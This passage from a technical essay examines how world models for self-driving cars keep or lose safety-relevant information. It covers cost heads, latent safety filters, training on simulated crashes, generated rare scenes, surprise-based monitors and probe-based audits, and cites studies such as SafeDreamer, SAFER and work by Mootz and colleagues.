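A similar problem arises in training, where most examples have no bearing on the hazard. In the earlier example, a hazard that appeared in 1 frame in 100,000 turned up about once every 390 batches. The other 389 batches adjust the network for other reasons and may undo part of what it learned about the hazard. The problem also gets worse as cars improve. At the rates implied by Waymo's analysis, human drivers would have an injury crash about every 260,000 miles, while Waymo's cars have one about every 1.5 million. Waymo's cars therefore have to drive more than five times as far as human drivers would to produce the same number of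 injury crashes to learn from.

The strength of the evidence that a fleet can handle a particular hazard depends on how many times its cars have encountered it, not on how many miles they have driven. If an obstacle appears once every 10 million miles, the fleet would meet it about 27 times in 271 million miles. Even if the cars handled all 27 encounters correctly, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate would be about 10%, so they could still fail to respond to the obstacle one time in ten. A clean record across many kinds of hazard puts a tighter limit on the average failure rate, but that average can be low even if the cars handle one kind badly.

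One approach Liu and Feng discuss is making dangerous situations less frequent. Waymo did this after the San Antonio flood by keeping its cars off roads that may flood. This protects passengers immediately, but the cars also record fewer floods, which leaves fewer examples for training the next version of the software to recognise water that is too deep to cross.

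## Training and monitoring methods that keep safety-relevant information

A fleet that meets a hazard only a few dozen times provides few examples to learn from, so developers have tried other ways to make a world model keep safety-relevant information. All of them require someone to know something about the hazard in advance. Training on the difference between frames assumes only that important things move, while weighting the loss around road users requires boxes marking their positions. Adding accident footage requires that someone has filmed accidents, and protecting one feature by training on another requires knowing that the two are related. The table lists what five other methods require.

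| Method | What the developer must know in advance |
|---|---|
| Predicting a reward or a safety cost | Which outcomes are harmful, with labelled examples |
| Staging failures in a simulator | Which mistakes to stage, and what the driver should have done instead |
| Generating rare scenes | A description of the scene, and a generator trained on something similar |
| Treating surprising input as an alarm | What ordinary input looks like |
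| Writing safety limits outside the model | The limits, and a way to measure whether the system is within them |

### Predicting harm alongside the future

A cost head is a small network that takes the latent representation as input and predicts a safety cost, a number that is zero in ordinary driving and high when something harmful happens. If the training loss includes the cost head's error, training pushes the encoder to keep information that helps predict harm.

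An early example is *SafeDreamer* (2023), which added costs to the Dreamer family of world models. It records a reward and a separate cost for every step, and trains two critics, networks that estimate the long-run total of each, on futures that the world model imagines. The agent then learns to maximise

$$J_r - \lambda\,(J_c - d),$$

where $J_r$ is the expected reward, $J_c$ the expected cost and $d$ the permitted cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ changes during training. It rises while the agent exceeds the limit, which makes harm more expensive, and falls when the agent is well within it. The developer therefore has to choose a limit, but not an exchange rate between progress and collisions.

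In their safety survey, Wang and colleagues count SafeDreamer as direct evidence that imagined futures can help an agent respect a cost limit. SafeDreamer was tested on simulated benchmarks, and they leave open whether the result carries over to real machines. They also point out that a limit on the average cost allows rare catastrophes. If the limit is an average of one unit of harm per trip, a car that does one unit of harm on every trip by scraping a kerb meets it, and so does a car that drives perfectly 999 times and then causes 1,000 units of harm on the next trip.

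A cost function also covers only the harms someone has specified. The Waymo car that the flood swept away in San Antonio didn't hit anybody, so a cost function that counted only collisions would have done little to train an encoder to record the water's depth. The risk is greatest in models such as MuZero, a game-playing system that learns to predict rewards and values without reconstructing its observations. Such a model may achieve what Wang and colleagues call task sufficiency (enough information to earn the reward) without safety sufficiency (enough to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones).

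### Where the safety labels enter

Many developers add a safety filter to an existing world model. The filter checks each proposed action and substitutes a backup action if the proposal looks dangerous. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that if a safe and an unsafe situation have the same representation, any filter that receives only the representation and the action must treat them alike, so it is wrong about one of them. For example, if an encoder has dropped the colour of the traffic light, a filter that relies on it can stop the car at every red light only by also stopping it at every green one.

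To measure how often this happens, they group recorded situations and actions with similar representations into cells. The overlap is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least that share of safe actions to avoid accepting any unsafe action in the data.

One study compared three designs in a task where a ball has to pass a block that is visible only to the camera. The first trained a safety classifier on top of a finished world model, the second added the safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third trained a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals. Unlike the classifier, it reads the camera image directly, so it can recover information that the world model's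 encoder dropped. However, the task was small and simulated, and a safety encoder would have to learn many more kinds of hazard on a street.

Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold with conformal calibration, which limits how often the filter accepts a hazard. The developer scores 99 recorded hazards not used in training and sets the threshold at the lowest score. If a new hazard comes from the same source as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so the chance that it scores lowest and is accepted is at most 1%. This limit holds however bad the classifier is, but a bad classifier will usually reject many more safe actions.

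This method is hard to apply to rare hazards because guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 0.1% takes at least 999 recorded hazards. The guarantee also covers only hazards from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so one based on pedestrians doesn't apply to a mattress.

An encoder cannot recover information that the sensors never captured. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot that had to lift a pan of wax off a hotplate before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter that used only an ordinary camera failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had a thermal camera succeeded every time. Using thermal images only during training improved the camera-only robot but also made it more cautious. This presumably works because wax visibly melts as it heats, so the encoder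 can learn from the thermal images which visible signs matter.

In a second task, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. The camera could see a spill once it happened, but not whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the prediction was that low for only one such movement. The camera-only encoder recorded spills well enough but lacked any sign that one was coming.

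### Learning from other drivers' mistakes

Recordings of good drivers contain few mistakes, and an agent that learns by trial and error has to make the mistakes itself. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a world model on mistakes that other agents made in simulation. These were 13 partly trained agents and an expert agent whose actions the researchers sometimes overrode, for example by holding the throttle when the expert would have braked. Episodes continued until the mistake had consequences, and the expert labelled every situation leading up to them with the action it would have taken. The first dataset contained 22 million steps and about 30,600 collisions.

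A collision-risk head uses the predicted representations to estimate the probability that a collision will have happened by each of the next 16 steps, which cover 1.6 seconds. The planner averages these probabilities, multiplies the average by 50 and subtracts the result from the plan's predicted return.

A head trained only on recordings can learn the wrong lesson about braking. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so hard braking often precedes a crash, and the head may conclude that braking causes crashes. To prevent this, the researchers took each recorded sequence of actions, made a copy with more braking, and had the model predict both futures. If $p_k$ is the predicted risk at step $k$ for the original and $p_k^{\text{brake}}$ the risk for the copy, training adds the penalty

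$$\max\big(0,\; p_k^{\text{brake}} - p_k\big).$$

The penalty is zero as long as braking harder doesn't raise the predicted risk. It updates only the risk head. If it also updated the predictor, training might reduce the penalty by making the original future look more dangerous.

This relies on an assumption that is usually true, but a car that brakes suddenly may be hit from behind. In one of the two simulators, the other vehicles replayed recorded paths and couldn't react, so Qu and colleagues left out the penalty when the model learned from its own driving there.

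Each version drove 76 routes through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator three times. The driving score, which has a maximum of 1, combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. DreamerV3 learned from the same final dataset without a separate risk head.

| System | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
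| Planner without the risk penalty | 20.6 | 31.7 | 0.62 |
| With the risk penalty | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.70 |
| After further training on its own driving | 8.8 | 20.6 | 0.77 |
| Retrained with more pedestrian encounters | 5.5 | 16.0 | 0.80 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.1 | 17.1 | 0.82 |

The first two rows use the same trained model, and adding the risk penalty cut pedestrian collisions by more than a third. For the last step, the researchers checked the data and found that only 2,896 of 21,287 analysed collisions involved a pedestrian, so they staged more encounters in which people stepped into the road.

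But DreamerV3 hit far fewer pedestrians than the finished system did. Its reward already penalised collisions, so an ordinary reward may provide much of the benefit of a risk head if there are enough recorded failures. The result didn't repeat in the second simulator, MetaDrive, where another vehicle deliberately cut across the car's path. DreamerV3 crashed in 44.3% of those scenarios and SAFER in 31.4%, though only SAFER had kept learning from its own driving. SAFER earned the highest reward, which mostly measures progress, but several other methods crashed less often, one in only 25.1% of scenarios.

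A good crash detector may still miss the crashes that matter, as SAFER's risk head did. For at least 95% of recorded collisions in the training data, the head gave a collision probability above 50% from one second before impact. It raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions. But when SAFER was driving, the head gave such a warning before only about 3 of its 67 collisions with vehicles and pedestrians. The planner compares 270 candidate plans and avoids those the head flags, so the remaining crashes are mostly ones the head underestimated. Qu and colleagues prove more generally that even if a model's errors average zero for every plan, picking the best-scoring plan favours plans the model overrates.

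SAFER also had an easier task than a car with cameras, because its input was a map-like view from above that marked nearby vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The experiments therefore show what a planner can learn about hazards that are already marked, but not whether an encoder would keep those hazards when it processes a camera image.

### Generating scenes that the fleet never met

Generative models can also supply rare events. In February, Waymo (2026) presented one that produces camera images together with lidar readings, which measure distance with laser pulses. Its examples include a tornado, a fire, a reckless driver leaving the road, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* explains that the model builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on large amounts of varied video. Further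 training lets the model turn what it learned from video into readings that match Waymo's own sensors. Waymo can therefore simulate situations its cars have never encountered, such as meeting an elephant.

So a generator can supply events that the fleet's data lacked, provided that its own, broader data contained something similar. When the driving model Vista was trained on videos without collisions, even a deliberate search for one in its output found nothing. Broad video collections probably include many floods but few if any lidar recordings of them, so the generator's simulation of how laser pulses behave on moving water may be unreliable.

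How much such errors matter depends on what the simulation is for. A simulation that tests whether a car recognises a flooded street mainly needs water that produces realistic sensor readings. One that teaches a planner when to turn back also has to get the consequences right, including the depth at which a car starts to float. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic pictures can hide physical errors, as in the robot videos described earlier.

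Unlike a learned world model, a conventional simulator such as CARLA needs no recordings of crashes, because programmers wrote rules for what happens when objects collide. But it contains only the hazards they put in.

Neither kind of simulation guarantees that a car will act on what it detects. Two months after Waymo showed its simulated flood, one of its cars detected floodwater in San Antonio and kept driving.

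### When surprise is the hazard

An alarm based on surprise seems to avoid the need to name hazards in advance. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, measure surprise as

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\;\|\;p(z_t \mid h_t)\,\big].$$

Here $h_t$ is the model's memory of the past and $x_t$ is the new observation. The distribution $p$ is the model's prediction of the representation before the observation arrives, and $q$ is its estimate afterwards. The KL divergence measures how much the two differ, and it is zero if the observation does not change the prediction.

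One method uses surprise to detect faulty sensors. If a car has several sensors, the method uses the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the rest. If the car has only one, the method measures the model's error in reconstructing each image. When that error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, the method tries a cleaned-up version of the image. If that fails too, the agent ignores the image and acts on the model's own prediction until an acceptable image arrives.

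The method worked well against the faults tested, which included glare, jitter, random noise and blocked views. In the driving and robot simulations, agents using it generally kept more of their score than agents using the alternatives. In the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always remained intact.

But a real hazard is surprising too. Suppose a child runs out from behind a van when the model had predicted an empty road. Only the roof camera detects the child, because the van still blocks a lower sensor's view. The least surprising combination of sensors therefore leaves out the roof camera. With a single camera, a distant child changes too few pixels to trigger the check, but an overturned lorry across the lane might trigger it. The car would then keep driving based on the model's prediction of a clear road.

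Zollicoffer and colleagues list new kinds of object among the disturbances that can disrupt an AI system, but they tested their method only on artificial sensor faults, so their results don't show how often it would reject a genuine hazard. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about cleaning training data, where an emergency stop or a half-hidden pedestrian may look like an outlier.

A better response to surprise is to keep the observation and slow down, which makes sense whether the camera is broken or the lorry is real. Zollicoffer and colleagues similarly suggest that a car could switch to a cautious policy, such as pulling over, after it rejects an image. The drawback is unnecessary stops, so the alarm has to distinguish dangerous from harmless novelty. Wang and colleagues propose comparing a model's uncertainty just before accidents with its uncertainty in scenes that are merely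 unfamiliar.

Monitoring surprise also can't reveal what the encoder doesn't record. A latent-prediction model doesn't reconstruct images, so the natural measure of surprise is the error in its predicted representation, $\|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|$. If the encoder doesn't record children, $z_{t+1}$ and the error are the same whether or not a child has stepped out. The monitor raises no alarm because the model correctly predicted a representation with no child in it. The proof by Mootz and colleagues covers such monitors as well as filters.

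Pixel error can in principle reveal the omission, but the signal may be tiny. In the earlier street scene, the child covers 0.1% of the image and the model gets those pixels wrong by 0.5, which adds 0.0005 to the mean absolute error. The foliage covers a third of the image with a typical error of 0.1, so it contributes about 0.033. If wind makes the mean absolute error vary with a standard deviation of 0.001, the threshold is five standard deviations, or 0.005, above its average, which is ten times what the child adds.

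### Limits that a prediction doesn't contain

Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that predicting what will happen is different from assuring safety, which requires a justified case that a system stays acceptably safe within explicitly stated conditions. Zou points out that world models usually leave information such as operating assumptions and safety constraints outside the model.

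A model may have learned, for example, that collisions are more common in fog. An engineer who has approved a car for clear weather needs to know how the car's safety changes as visibility falls, and at what point the approval no longer applies. The engineer may not be able to work this out from a correlation in past data, for the same reason that a risk head can learn from recordings that braking is dangerous.

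*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a separate model that represents the conditions for safe operation in a form that people can read and machines can check. The conditions cover the system's surroundings and its own state.

Waymo's recalls suggest that explicit limits on a planner can help only when the perception system detects the danger. The car in San Antonio had detected the water, so a rule that it must stop unless it has established that the water ahead is shallow could have stopped it. The cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the signs, so a rule against entering closed ramps wouldn't have helped.

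### Auditing a trained model

A developer can test directly whether a model has kept the facts it needs. The test starts with a list of safety-relevant features and the action each should change. For a street, the list might include the colour of the traffic light, a child's position and posture, ice, the depth of standing water and a police officer's hand signal. The developer can find more entries in crash reports and recalls.

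The overlap measure can also help find features that nobody thought of, because it needs only a record of which actions turned out safe. If safe and unsafe cases share a cell, an auditor can look at the original images to see how the cases differ.

The next step is to train a probe for each feature. Accuracy alone is a poor measure because most frames are safe. In the wax experiment, a probe on the ordinary camera's representation was 87% accurate at detecting overheating, but it removed only about 22% of the uncertainty. With the thermal camera, the figures were 97% and 80%. A separate score for the moments when a feature changes is also useful. Qu and colleagues tested whether SAFER's world model could predict 1.6 seconds ahead whether a pedestrian would be near the car's path. It was right 98% of the time overall, but only 57% when the answer was about to change, compared with 51% for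 assuming no change.

If a probe fails to detect a feature, the auditor can train a separate network on the camera images. If that network succeeds, the encoder dropped the feature. If it also fails, the camera may not capture the feature, and the car may need another sensor.

The auditor then changes each feature in the input while keeping everything else the same. Mootz and colleagues use pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same push is safe in one and hazardous in the other. A street version could show the same child facing the road in one scene and walking away from it in the other. Simulators and test tracks are better for this than edited photographs, since a model might react to traces of the editing. For comparison, some pairs should differ only in something that shouldn't affect the plan, such as a litter bin.

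Finally, the auditor checks whether the planner's choice changes. Wang and colleagues call a prediction error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plan ranks as safest. They define the test for two versions of a model, but it works equally well for two versions of a scene. This result, together with those from the probe and the forecast, indicates where to look for the fault.

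| Probe detects the feature | Forecast changes | Action changes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The sensors missed the feature, or the encoder dropped it |
| Yes | No | No | The predictor ignored the feature or averaged its effects away |
| Yes | Yes | No | The planner gave the danger too little weight |
| No | Yes | Yes | The probe was too weak, or the model reacted to a side effect of the alteration |
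| Yes | Yes | Yes | No fault in these scenes |

If the encoder dropped the feature, a search of the training data can show whether the model had examples to learn from. If the action changes, a closed-loop test is still needed to check whether it changes early enough.

By the rule used earlier for deaths per mile, 300 pairs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, for scenes like those in the test. This result applies only to the model tested, because retraining can change what a model represents or responds to, as the collage experiments and the audits of motion forecasters showed. A developer therefore has to repeat the audit after each retraining, even for features that the previous version handled perfectly.
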